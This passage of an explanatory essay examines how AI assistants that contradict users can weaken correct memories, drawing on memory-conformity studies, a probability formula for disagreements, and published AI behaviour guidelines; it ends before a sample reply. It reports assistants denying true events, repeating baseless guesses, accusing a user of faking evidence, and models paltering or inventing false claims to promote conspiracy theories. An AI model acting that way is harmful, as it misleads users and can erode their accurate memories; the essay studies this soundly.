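People do care who had the better view. In *I saw it for longer than you*, Gabbert, Memon and Wright told pairs of people that one partner had looked at some pictures for twice as long as the other, when both had looked for the same time. Any difference in how much the partners conformed would then come from what they believed about each other rather than how well they had seen the pictures. Allan, Midjord and colleagues (2012) used the same idea with a virtual partner in *Memory conformity and the perceived accuracy of Self versus Other*. In that experiment, mentioned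 earlier, a short look at a scene made people rely more on the partner only if they thought the partner had seen more.

General authority also seems to make disagreement harder to resist. In *The Effect of Expertise on Memory Conformity*, Williamson, Weber and Robertson tested informational influence by varying the supposed expertise of a planted witness. In *Intelligence, Authority, and Blame Conformity* (2020), researchers introduced the planted witness as a police officer, as a PhD student, or with no description. Participants were significantly more likely to blame the wrong person for a crime if the police officer or PhD student had suggested that person.

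A police officer might reasonably be better at observing crimes, but a PhD student has no such advantage, so participants apparently treated general intelligence as a reason to trust someone's account of a particular event. People who think of an AI assistant as highly intelligent could make the same error. However, the planted witness had supposedly seen the crime, whereas an assistant that wasn't on the call has no first-hand knowledge of it. Blame is also partly a judgement, so participants could change their minds about it without remembering the crime differently.

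In the AI experiments described earlier, people deferred more to an AI with a good reputation or track record. Someone who has used an assistant for months to check facts and fix spreadsheets can judge it by a similar record, but that record is almost no evidence of how well the assistant knows what her colleague said.

Repetition may also build authority. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) concludes from four experiments that a source seems more credible when people have encountered its statements before. O'Donnell and colleagues mention a related idea from Foster's study, that a witness who repeats a claim seems more credible because she is consistent.

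Consistency is much weaker evidence of accuracy in a language model than in a human witness. People who invent or guess often change their story, but, as described earlier, models tend to be more confident in an answer when it appears as their own previous reply. A model can therefore repeat a bad guess simply because it has already made it. A user who assumes the assistant wouldn't keep saying "the 24th" without some basis would be relying on a rule that works better for people than for models.

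### When people forget who said it

A source's authority matters less over time, so distrusting a chatbot may not protect a user for long. O'Donnell and colleagues cite earlier research showing that sources with low credibility mislead witnesses less than those with high credibility. A sceptical user might therefore feel safe because she knows that chatbots make things up.

A user's scepticism only helps while she remembers that the claim came from a chatbot. Psychologists have long studied a "sleeper effect", in which a message from an untrustworthy source becomes more persuasive later, as people forget where it came from. Weaver and colleagues compare their Princeton result to this effect. A user could correctly dismiss the assistant's date on Monday, then recall "the 24th" while drafting an email on Friday and forget that it came from the assistant.

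She would also have to forget the argument, and people probably remember a claim's source better after disputing it for ten minutes than after reading it once in a summary. No study has followed users after a dispute with an assistant to see how long they remember which version was the assistant's, so the risk that they forget the source is plausible but not demonstrated.

### Sounding certain

People usually have some reason to give more weight to a confident witness. Among the students who watched the bank drama, those who felt surer of an answer were more often right, as long as nobody had misled them about that detail.

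Experiments suggest that other people's confidence can influence what someone remembers and how sure they are. Craig Thorley at the University of Liverpool found that witnesses can contaminate each other's memory of who committed a crime, and that their confidence affects how likely this is (Medical Xpress, *Confidence influences eyewitness memory of crimes*, 2016). In another experiment, mentioned in *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity*, people saw a partner's confidence on a ten-point scale and became more confident themselves when the partner was very sure.

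That paper also explains why the evidence is more limited than it might seem. In one of the few experiments to vary a partner's confidence during a real discussion, the researchers didn't record what participants remembered beforehand, so they couldn't be certain that anyone had changed an answer. The planted partner also expressed doubt with phrases such as "maybe", which people can interpret differently, and may not have spoken the same way each time.

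A machine can deliver its claims more uniformly than a person can, which makes the effect of stated confidence easier to test. In Allan's experiment, an AI partner labelled its answers, and people followed those marked "very likely" more than others, even when the labels were uninformative. The labels were words on a screen, without the vocal signs of human confidence. But people saw them before answering, so the experiment tested whether stated confidence makes help more attractive, not whether it can make people abandon an answer they have already given.

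*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show that people resist an AI more when it is more confident. Its 373 participants judged whether written accounts of events such as surgery, a car accident or a missed work deadline were true or contained lies. Each account came with a verdict from a supposed lie-detecting AI, shown on a slider from −50 (very confident that it was a lie) to +50 (very confident that it was true), and participants answered on a slider of their own. The more confidently the AI called an account a lie, the further participants' answers were from its verdict. When it called an account true, the gap didn't depend significantly on its confidence.

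Some of this could result from how the researchers measured the gap. Suppose someone ignores the AI and sets her slider at +10. She is 15 points from a hesitant verdict of −5 and 55 points from a confident verdict of −45, though the AI's confidence had no effect on her. If the confident verdict instead moves her from +10 to −15, she is still 30 points from it, twice her distance from the hesitant verdict she ignored. The researchers didn't ask for an answer before showing the AI's verdict, so the gap can't show whether confidence attracted people or put them off.

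Other results from the experiment suggest that people did listen to the AI. Some saw a version that was right 89% of the time, and others saw one that was right 54% of the time. Given a random pair of one true and one false account, people with the better AI had a 76% chance of rating the true one as more truthful, compared with 57% for people with the worse AI. The better AI alone would have had a 90% chance, so people largely followed it but lost some of the benefit by overruling it.

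People may also resist this kind of verdict in particular because, as Loconte and colleagues note, they generally assume others are honest, and accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences. An assistant that says "your colleague said the 24th" isn't accusing anyone of lying, so the result is weak support for the idea that users in general will reject an assistant because it sounds too sure. It may be more relevant to disputes like Karpathy's, in which Gemini accused him of faking his evidence.

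Misinformation also makes people's confidence a less reliable sign that they are right. In the first experiment by O'Donnell and colleagues, students who had read a wrong detail were right only about half the time, whether they felt sure or not. In the second, misled students did clearly better than chance only when they gave the highest confidence rating. If AI pushback has a similar effect, users can't settle the dispute afterwards by how sure they feel, unless they are very sure.

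### How much of this applies to correct memories

Of the four features, confidence is most closely linked to people giving up a correct memory. In the storybook experiment described earlier, both partners began with correct answers, and the more confident one tended to win the argument. But the researchers didn't decide who would be confident, so the confident partners may also have argued better or remembered more.

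The experiments on repeated misinformation are relevant to firsthand memory because they tested people on things they had watched. They show that repetition produces more wrong answers, but they didn't record which details each person remembered before the wrong version appeared, so we can't tell how many wrong answers replaced a right one. The experiment with the police officer and the PhD student has the same limitation. Jones and colleagues did record correct answers first, and found that a good track record made their AI much harder to resist, but their participants were defending answers to puzzles and factual questions rather than firsthand memories.

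Illusory truth is the furthest from the deadline case. Its evidence comes mainly from trivia, headlines and claims about the world. Applying it to the call assumes that a familiar date can compete with the memory of a voice as a familiar falsehood competes with general knowledge. It also assumes that the effect persists during an open argument, but Ye and colleagues found a small effect when people judged statements from the start, which counts against that assumption.

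## What helps people keep a correct memory?

People keep a correct memory more easily when it is strong to begin with. According to PsyPost's *Detecting misinformation can improve memory later*, wrong information misled people more about the less memorable details of an event. A date mentioned once during a work call isn't very memorable, so the user with the deadline is easier to mislead about it.

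Looking at the original for longer doesn't always help. Carnero-Sierra and Menor (2021), in *Aging Does Not Enhance Social Contagion Effect*, showed 40 people pictures of household scenes for either 15 or 60 seconds each. Participants then recalled the objects, taking turns with written answers that supposedly came from an earlier participant and included objects that weren't in the pictures. Those who had looked for longer falsely recalled about as many of these objects as the others. The type of object mattered more, as people falsely recalled objects they would expect to find, such as a pan in a kitchen, more often than unexpected ones.

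A memory is also easier to disturb when it is one of several similar memories. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026), about 300 people watched four videos of surveillance missions with the same basic plot but different details. They then heard another agent's partly wrong account of the first mission. When they answered questions about that mission without having been warned, they repeated 11% of the wrong details that came from one of the other missions, compared with 6% of those that came from none of them. If the user's colleague had mentioned the 24th on another call about another project, the assistant's date would match something she had heard him say.

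Emotional content gives some protection. In the experiment by Kensinger and colleagues, people accepted 66% of the neutral items that the planted partner had made up, compared with about 54% of the emotional ones. They accepted about 23% of the false items that the partner hadn't mentioned, whether emotional or not, so emotion reduced the partner's influence without removing it. This may be because people expect to remember emotional things, and so doubt a partner who mentions one they don't recall.

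### Age, personality and trust in one's own memory

In the experiment with the written cards, the 20 participants aged 60 to 88 recalled 31% of the real objects, while the 20 younger ones recalled 45%. Yet the older group didn't falsely recall significantly more of the suggested objects. Older adults usually remember less about an event, which should make them easier to mislead, but the researchers suggest that the social side of the task may cancel out this disadvantage. They also acknowledge that their groups were too small to detect a modest difference.

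However, Wylie, Patihis and colleagues (2014), in *Misinformation Effect in Older versus Younger Adults*, combined the results of many studies and found that misleading information distorted older adults' memories more than younger adults', with the largest effects among the oldest. This is probably a better guide to how age affects resistance to a wrong detail from an assistant, though it doesn't show how well older people keep a correct memory when someone argues with them.

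Personality seems to make only a modest difference. *Online misinformation can distort witnesses' memories* compared 66 people's resistance to a partner's errors with their scores on personality questionnaires. People who go along with others to avoid confrontation were less resistant (a correlation of −0.35), as were those who dislike ambiguity (−0.27). People who see themselves as independent were slightly more resistant (0.25). But the researchers tested ten such correlations, so some of these results could be due to chance, and similar analyses elsewhere found no link between memory conformity and susceptibility to social influence. People with higher cognitive ability also tend to resist misinformation better, though no single trait seems to protect anyone completely.

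Self-esteem made no significant difference in that study. Trust in one's own memory may matter more, since people who strongly distrust their memory are more likely to stop believing in events they still remember. Malwina Szpitalak and Romuald Polczyk developed a technique called reinforced self-affirmation to increase this trust. People recall their greatest achievements, then receive positive feedback on how they did in a memory task. In a direct comparison, the technique reduced the effect of misinformation more than a warning did, although the warning also helped.

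The technique makes people more willing to rely on their memory without improving it. That would help the user who remembers her deadline correctly, but it could also make someone who had misheard the date harder to correct.

### Does it help to recall the event first?

Recalling something usually makes it easier to remember later, so a witness who gives an early account should be harder to mislead. Fiona Gabbert and colleagues developed the Self-Administered Interview for this purpose, a booklet that guides witnesses through writing a full account of an event soon after they see it, without an interviewer. In 2012, they reported that it helped protect witnesses against misleading information they encountered later.

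In 2009, however, Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich reported that people who took a memory test before receiving misinformation were more likely to repeat it. Psychologists call this retrieval-enhanced suggestibility, and Gordon and Thomas (2017), in *The forward effects of testing on eyewitness memory*, note that researchers have found it consistently.

A likely explanation is that a test also helps people learn from whatever comes next. People who have just tried to answer a question about a detail pay more attention when a later account mentions it. They learn what the account says equally well whether it is right or wrong, and a wrong detail may then come to mind more easily than what they saw.

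The original memory can survive misinformation. In one experiment, warning people about the quality of the misleading account reduced the harm from early testing, so they must still have had access to some of the original details. But when the warning and the final test came a day later, people could no longer use the warning effectively. Warnings given before the misinformation may be more useful. Tufts Now's *Warning Witnesses of the Possibility of Misinformation Helps Protect Their Memory Accuracy* (2020) reports that these reduced errors even when people took repeated tests.

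Researchers haven't settled exactly when early recall helps and when it does harm. One suggestion is that free recall does less harm than answering specific questions, which would fit the success of Gabbert's booklet. The learning explanation also implies that early recall is riskiest when people treat what they hear next as the correct answer.

An assistant could easily create those conditions. If it asks the user when her draft is due, she has to recall the date. If it then replies that the deadline is the 24th, the reply looks like feedback on her answer. She would be safer if she wrote down what her colleague said straight after the call, before anyone questioned it. She could also check the note later instead of relying on her memory.

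### Is open disagreement safer than a hidden error?

Discrepancy detection is psychologists' term for noticing that misinformation conflicts with what you remember. It helps people resist the misinformation, and it can also go along with better memory than usual. In *When Misinformation Improves Memory*, Putnam, Sungkhasettee and Roediger (2017) showed people slides of events, then written accounts that changed some of the details. In the memory test, participants also reported whether each detail had changed between the slides and the account.

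Washington University's *Misinformation may improve event recall, study finds* (2017) describes a study in which misinformation made people less accurate overall. But when people had noticed that a detail had changed and still remembered the change during the test, they recognised the original detail better than they would have without any misinformation. Putnam concludes that people who notice an error won't develop a false memory.

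That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Someone who remembers that a hammer became a screwdriver must remember the hammer, so the researchers were partly selecting cases in which people already had a good memory of the original. Noticing the change may still have helped, since it would bring the hammer back to mind and give people another chance to learn it.

Studies of warnings provide better evidence that noticing errors helps, because researchers can randomly assign who gets a warning. Higham and colleagues (2017) say the evidence is less mixed for warnings given before misinformation than for those given afterwards. They think early warnings probably work by letting people spot errors as they encounter them. Early warnings don't always work, however, and one failed to protect people from the robot's wrong words.

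This suggests that an open contradiction should be safer than a wrong date slipped into a plan, because the user can't miss it. Each time a user objects that her colleague said the 14th, she also has to recall what he said, which may strengthen the memory.

But people also give up correct answers in open disagreements. In the storybook experiment, partners knew that they disagreed about the accomplice, and most pairs still ended up agreeing. When researchers denied actions that participants had really performed, many participants lost belief that they had performed them, even though they could hardly have missed the conflict.

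Both sets of results make sense if open disagreement protects recollection better than it protects belief. A date hidden in a plan can become part of what the user remembers without her considering whether it is right. Open disagreement makes her consider it, but she may decide that the assistant knows better. On this view, she would be less likely to start remembering her colleague saying "the 24th", but could still conclude that she had misheard him. No experiment with an AI assistant has directly compared hidden errors with open disagreement.

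The protection from noticing a conflict may also fade once people forget it. Putnam and colleagues found the benefit when people still remembered the conflict at the test.

### Warnings after the damage

Warnings can also help people who have already taken in misinformation. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, combined 25 papers in which researchers warned people just before a memory test. By their main measure, the warnings reduced the misinformation effect to 43% of its usual size. The studies that allowed a full comparison produced these average scores:

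| | Correct without a warning | Correct with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Details without misinformation | 74.7% | 71.4% |
| Details with misinformation | 51.5% | 63.3% |

The gap between the two kinds of detail shrank from about 23 percentage points to eight, mostly because answers improved on the details that the misinformation had targeted.

Some of that improvement could come from people rejecting the wrong answer, which is enough to get a two-choice question right. But only four of the 40 results for warned people's memory of the original details came from the standard two-choice test. About 40% came from recall tests, in which people who know that "screwdriver" is wrong still have to remember "hammer". The effect of misinformation on memory of the original details that remained after a warning was similar in recall and recognition tests, so warnings probably help people find memories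 they would otherwise have missed.

Warnings worked best when they explained why the misinformation was there. In three of the papers, researchers told participants the purpose of the experiment before testing them, and no significant misinformation effect remained. Telling people that the source was biased or incompetent worked no better than other warnings. Both results are uncertain because few studies tested these approaches.

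Warnings vary a lot in how well they work. Higham and colleagues list studies in which warnings removed the effect and others in which the effect stayed strong. It stayed strong in Lindsay's experiment, in the condition where people found it hard to tell the misleading account from the original event. By the same logic, a warning might help the user less if her assistant had spoken to her, because she would have to tell apart two voices instead of a voice and some text.

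A warning also did little for the people who watched the four surveillance missions. Smołka and Rubínová told half of them that other people's reports can contain mistakes and that they should rely on their own memory. The warning didn't increase correct answers in any test. In the multiple-choice test, it reduced acceptance of wrong details that came from none of the missions (15.5%, versus 24.5% without the warning, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations), but it made no significant difference to acceptance of details from the other missions. Someone trying to remember one of many similar calls may therefore get little help from a general reminder to trust their own memory.

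Warnings can also make people doubt accurate information, which psychologists call the tainted truth effect. In the table, accuracy on details without misinformation fell by 3.3 points after a warning, though this could be chance. *Trained but still tricked* (Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer example, in which people who had received no misinformation gave fewer correct answers after a warning.

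### Teaching people how memory goes wrong

A warning can point out which detail is false only if somebody knows what really happened. Some researchers have instead tried teaching people where memory errors come from, so that they can check their own memories. *Sensitization instructions can reduce the misinformation effect* (2024) found that this reduced the harm from misinformation and made people less overconfident in the answers they felt surest of. The gains are fairly small. Bücken and colleagues describe two experiments in which an educational video raised accuracy on the details people had been misled about, from about 59% to 64% in one and from about 56% to 62% in the other.

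Similar teaching has had larger effects on false memories of childhood. In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed*, Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues (2021) repeatedly interviewed people about plausible events that had never happened to them, such as getting lost. After three interviews, 27% of people given mild suggestions and 56% of those given strong ones had formed a false memory or belief. The strong suggestions included guided imagery and encouragement to try harder to remember, according to *Unringing the bell*.

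The interviewers then explained that what seems like a memory can come from a photograph or a family story, and that people can develop false memories. The false memory rates fell to about 15% and 25%, the same as after the first interview. The explanations had less effect on participants' memories of true events. A year later, after the researchers had told participants the truth, only 5% still had a false memory.

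Bücken, Riesthuis and colleagues tried a similar approach with 294 people and found no benefit. After the training, about a quarter of participants reported a false memory or belief, the same as in the group that did an unrelated task. One difference is that these participants were told they had confirmed the false event themselves a week earlier. A reminder that other people can plant memories may not help those who think the information came from themselves. An AI assistant is an outside source, so in that respect its users are more like the people in Oeberst's study.

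But those people's memories were false. The user's memory is true, so if someone told her during the argument that memory is unreliable, she might take it as a reason to believe the assistant. True memories held up fairly well in Oeberst's study, but nobody told participants that those events hadn't happened.

### Do warnings about AI work?

General warnings about AI do little on their own, at least for opinions. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,223 people in total. Most participants read a misleading AI-written article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They then rated how much they agreed with statements on the subject.

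In the first experiment, some readers saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It had no detectable effect on their opinions. Others first read a passage explaining that AI systems can repeat human biases and invent facts. This lowered their trust in AI, but the article influenced them about as much as it did everyone else.

In the second experiment, some readers learned afterwards that fact-checkers had found the article misleading, and read criticisms of the theory. This correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. A longer version of the general warning, given before the article, reduced it by 0.25, though that reduction could be due to chance. When readers got both, their opinions no longer differed significantly from those of people who hadn't seen the misleading arguments.

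The researchers think the general warning failed on its own because readers didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the article. The user with the deadline does know something relevant, because she was on the call, so a reminder that assistants make mistakes might help her more than it helped these readers. But she can't easily get the specific correction that worked best, since only her colleague could confirm what he said.

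Even a specific warning may not fully cancel the influence of false information. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched an AI-generated video of a woman who accused a local politician of being the driver. Some first saw a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and was probably false. These warned viewers thought the politician was less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely than people who never saw the video did.

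## How should an assistant disagree with what a user remembers?

Warnings and early notes leave users to protect their own memories. Developers could also change how an assistant responds when its information conflicts with a user's memory. The assistant can't give in every time, because users are sometimes wrong. How much its contradiction should count depends on how reliable it and the user each are about the event.

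### The arithmetic of a disagreement

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as the 14th and the 24th, and nothing favours either one beforehand. The user's memory is right with probability *m* and the machine is right with probability *a*. Their mistakes are independent, meaning that one being wrong doesn't make the other more or less likely to be wrong. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the user is:

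*m*(1 − *a*) / [*m*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *m*)*a*]

The formula divides the chance that the user is right and the machine is wrong by the sum of that chance and the chance that the machine is right and the user is wrong.

If a user's memory is right 95% of the time and an assistant is right 80% of the time, they should disagree on about 230 of 1,000 questions. The user will be right in 190 of those cases and the assistant in 40, so the user is right in 83% of their disagreements.

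| Reliability of the memory (*m*) | Reliability of the machine (*a*) | Chance that the user is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 83% |
| 70% | 90% | 21% |
| 95% | 50% (a pure guess) | 95% |
| 70% | 50% (a pure guess) | 70% |

An assistant that wasn't on the call and has no record of it can only guess what the colleague said, so its disagreement shouldn't change how sure the user is about the deadline. Its accuracy on other questions doesn't matter, because *a* is its reliability about this one remark. It might do slightly better than chance if it knows how long drafts usually take. Even if it were right 60% of the time, though, a user with a 95% reliable memory should only drop to 93% confidence.

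Repetition doesn't change the result either. If the user treated three denials from the 80% reliable machine as three independent checks, her chance of being right would seem to fall from 83% after the first denial to 23% after the third. She would conclude that she was probably wrong, although she had learned nothing new since the first reply. Repeating "the 14th" three times doesn't make her any more likely to be right, either.

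Suppose instead that the machine finds new evidence after its first denial, such as notes by someone else on the call, and that such notes are right 90% of the time. If they also give the 24th, the user's chance of being right falls from 83% to about 35%, and she should probably change her mind. This holds only if the machine didn't base its first answer on those notes. Otherwise, she would be counting the same evidence twice. Similarly, a project plan isn't independent evidence if somebody filled it in from the machine's earlier reply.

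### How reliable is a memory that feels certain?

It is hard to know what value of *m* to use. The best-known work on this question concerns witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. John Wixted and Gary Wells reviewed it in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017) and concluded that when police run a line-up properly and record the witness's confidence straight away, high-confidence identifications are very accurate and low-confidence ones are much less so. Confidence that a witness expresses later, for example in court, is a poorer guide, because by then other people may have told her that she picked the right person.

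That makes 95% believable for some confident memories that nobody has interfered with. It doesn't show that 95% is right for a date mentioned on a call last week, since recognising a face is different from recalling a number. The "14th" and the "24th" also sound alike, so there is good reason to set *m* a little lower.

How well confidence predicts accuracy also depends on the question. Jones and colleagues used misleading puzzles, and many people who felt sure of their answers were wrong. An assistant therefore can't enter 0.95 into the formula just because a user says "I'm 95% sure."

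The lesson from line-ups that carries over best is that the user should go by how sure she was before the assistant contradicted her, because misinformation makes later confidence less informative. If she uses her later confidence, she also risks counting the contradiction twice. Suppose a denial from the 80% reliable machine has already lowered her confidence from 95% to 83%. If she then counts the same denial against that 83%, she will end up at about 54%.

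### When the user is the one who is wrong

A man may sincerely remember that he hasn't taken his evening tablet when he took it an hour ago. If his automatic dispenser's log shows that he took it, and the log is right 90% of the time while his memory of taking tablets is right 70% of the time, there is only a 21% chance that he is right. An assistant that deferred to him could help him take a double dose. Some people with dementia may often be in this position. A person with delusions may also describe frightening events as things they saw themselves, and an assistant that agreed could make the delusions worse.

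Contradicting people can also help them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale, and 16% of these participants moved by at least 40 points. These beliefs were about public matters rather than personal memories, and the model had plenty of evidence on them. But the results show what people would lose if developers trained assistants never to challenge them.

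An assistant should consider the consequences of each possible mistake as well as who is more likely to be right, because one mistake may be far worse than the other. An 83% chance of being right isn't high enough to justify taking a second dose of a dangerous drug. In the deadline case, the user's date is the safer one to plan for. If she plans for the 14th and the draft is due on the 24th, she finishes ten days early, whereas the opposite mistake makes her miss the deadline. An assistant could therefore plan for the 14th even if it had fairly good evidence for the 24th, and leave the question open until she has asked her colleague.

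### Keeping the model to accurate claims

Researchers have tested a few ways to make AI disagreement safer, but not in long disputes about a user's own memory. One of the simplest is to tell the model not to say anything false.

When Costello and colleagues had the standard version of GPT-4o argue for a conspiracy theory, belief in it rose by 11.9 points. In a separate experiment, they instructed the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by 4.6 points. The model remained almost as effective at arguing against conspiracy theories, lowering belief by 11.0 points with the instruction and 12.9 points without it. The share of the model's claims for the theories that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9% with the instruction.

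Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed. In these, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect, largely by choosing true facts that misled people, which the researchers call paltering.

In a dispute about memory, an assistant could easily palter, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, it could say that people often mishear dates when it has no evidence that this user did.

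A model can also obey such an instruction only if it can tell what is true. It can check a well-known conspiracy theory against its training data, but it has no data on a private call. When ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture, its answer matched its training data. The instruction "don't assert anything you have no evidence for" would help in these cases, and is stricter than "don't say anything you think is false". Nobody has tested whether it would protect users' memories.

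Developers may be able to build such limits into a model instead of relying on an instruction. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues told four newer models that they could invent evidence. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 21% of conversations, and 3.6% of its claims were false. The other three tried in at least 88% of conversations, and between 41% and 89% of their claims were false.

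The experiments also give an assistant a reason to withdraw a mistake openly. After the standard GPT-4o had promoted a theory, participants learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 15.4 points, to slightly below where it had started. Similarly, an assistant that discovers its error should probably say that the 24th was wrong and explain where that date came from, instead of quietly changing it in the plan. But the correction in this experiment came immediately, and it changed beliefs rather than memories. In the doctored-video experiment, people still partly remembered the fake actions after researchers told them the videos were doctored, so an assistant's apology may not fully remove a false memory that its mistake created.

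### Saying how sure it is, and why

An assistant could also state how likely each of its claims is to be true. Allan and colleagues aimed for what they call a "Goldilocks zone", in which people trust an AI as much as its accuracy deserves. Their likelihood labels affected how much people relied on the AI even when the labels were meaningless, so labels are useful only if they are accurate. Jones and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on human advisers whose confidence better matched their accuracy, which suggests that people reward advisers for being honest about doubt.

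Accurate labels may be hard to produce, since models tend to be overconfident in their own earlier replies. Each label would also have to apply to a single claim, because one reply can mix a well-supported statement with a baseless one. An assistant that has just read the project plan can be almost certain that the plan lists the 24th while knowing nothing about what the colleague said on the call. For the colleague's remark, "I have no information" is probably better than "50%", which looks like the result of an analysis.

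The evidence for showing records is mixed. The medication robot's records made people much less likely to blame the user's memory, but didn't significantly change their decisions.

Records can be wrong too. *Who Should I Believe?* points out that several members of a household may be able to edit a robot's information, and that someone could change it maliciously, as in domestic abuse. Some participants had a more innocent explanation, that the clocks had gone forward or back. An assistant should therefore show who last changed an entry and when, so that the user can judge whether the entry is a reason to doubt her memory. This recommendation is an inference, because the study didn't vary how much of an entry's history people could see.

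### Options that rest on inference

The remaining ideas follow from research on people or from the arithmetic, and no experiment has tested them in a memory dispute with an AI assistant.

An assistant could say what it can know about the event. People take into account what a human partner could have seen, so they might give less weight to an assistant that reminds them it wasn't there. The reminder should be specific to the disputed event, such as "I have no recording of that call," because ChatGPT's general disclaimer about mistakes had no detectable effect on readers' opinions.

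The same advice applies when the dispute is about the chat itself. A user may correctly remember giving the assistant a date that morning, and the assistant may reply that she never mentioned one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains that ChatGPT may cut parts of a very long conversation from what the model can process, and that the user may not know which parts it can still see. If the message with the date was cut, the denial is not evidence that she misremembered, even though she would naturally assume that the assistant has the whole transcript. The assistant should tell her that it may not have the earlier messages, and she can scroll up to check.

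The assistant could also ask for the user's account before offering its own. This would record what she remembered, and how sure she was, before anyone contradicted her. But recalling a detail can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer given right afterwards. The assistant should probably ask, save the answer where she can find it, and suggest another date only if it has a source for one.

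If the user objects, the assistant should either offer new evidence or stop arguing. Stating the same claim a third time adds no evidence, and experiments with written reports suggest that it can mislead people further. The assistant can still correct the user. It could look for a newer plan, suggest whom to ask, or say once that it still sees a different date.

Lastly, an assistant can point out a conflict without blaming the user's memory. It can say "The plan has a different date," which leaves several explanations open, rather than "You must have misheard," which assumes one that the assistant can't check. Denying a true memory can lower a person's belief in it, though nobody has compared different wordings of the same contradiction.

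### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec twice since the summer in ways relevant to these disputes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. It also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

A larger revision followed on 29 October. It organises the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

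An assistant that followed these principles wouldn't tell a user what her colleague had said on a call it knew nothing about. But a rule on false premises could also work against her. If the model has the 24th in its notes, "my draft is due on the 14th" will look like a false premise even if she is right. The model has to check how reliable its information is before it corrects her, and that step failed in the dispute about Maduro.

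The October revision also has a new subsection on context, which, according to Newsroom America, explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. Understanding what people want is different from deciding what happened to them. A saved note may be good evidence that a user likes short emails but poor evidence of what someone said to her last week.

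The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions of the spec similar in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A disputed private memory is a hard case because giving in and holding firm can both be mistakes. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its released models didn't yet fully follow the spec.

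### What Anthropic tells Claude to do

Anthropic sets out its general principles in a document called Claude's constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also tells Claude not to deceive people through technically true statements or selective emphasis, which would rule out using either to mislead users about their memories.

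More specific rules are in the system prompts, the instructions that Anthropic's apps give Claude at the start of every conversation. The 9 November version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the end of May 2026 as the date after which the model's knowledge is unreliable. It tells Claude to neither confirm nor deny claims about later events if it can't verify them without a search.

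If ChatGPT had followed such a rule in January, it would have told Wired that it didn't know whether the United States had captured Maduro. Read literally, the rule also covers last week's call, which took place after May, but not a conversation from 2025. It seems meant for news, though, since it suggests a web search, and no search will find what a colleague said.

The prompt also describes an event that Claude Opus 5 has no training data about, and tells Claude not to deny it. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. A notice like this should work well for an event that a company knows users will ask about, but nobody can write one for every news story, let alone every private conversation.

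Sometimes Claude is in a better position than the user to know what happened. If a user writes as though she has attached a file, the prompt requires Claude to check, because she may have forgotten to upload it. Claude can see whether there is a file, and it should tell her plainly if there isn't one. But if a parent asks about an over-the-counter medicine for a child and Claude can't find the product's label, it mustn't give a dose from memory. It has to send the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. That seems a good model for other high-stakes disputes, because it sends both parties to a better source.

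Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) contains the 1 September prompt for a model that Anthropic has since replaced with Fable 5.2. Two of its instructions fit the deadline case better than anything in the November prompt for Opus 5. Claude should say it doesn't know, instead of guessing, when it has no real basis for a fact. It should also avoid claims about a user's mental state, because it relies on what users tell it and can't verify it. "You must have misheard" comes close to such a claim.

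Both prompts tell Claude not to reinforce the beliefs of someone who shows signs of psychosis or is losing touch with reality, but add that "reasonable disagreements" between Claude and a person don't count as such signs. This exception is an important protection for people who insist on something that seems implausible to a model. A user who said in January that American forces had seized the president of Venezuela might have seemed deluded to a model whose training data ended in 2024.

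Neither prompt includes a way to decide whether a user's correction is right. Claude should own its mistakes and fix them, but it first has to recognise them. The advice on criticism is to take responsibility without "surrender", which is sensible when a user is abusive. But a user who is right may also be rude after a third denial, and Claude would have to judge the evidence regardless of her tone.

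The published prompts only partly show how Claude behaves. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that they are one version, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that the company doesn't publish the others. Training also shapes Claude's behavior, so Opus 5 may follow an instruction that its published prompt doesn't include.

### A reply for the deadline case

Suppose the assistant has a project plan that lists the 24th, and the user has just objected that she heard her colleague say the 14th. It could answer:

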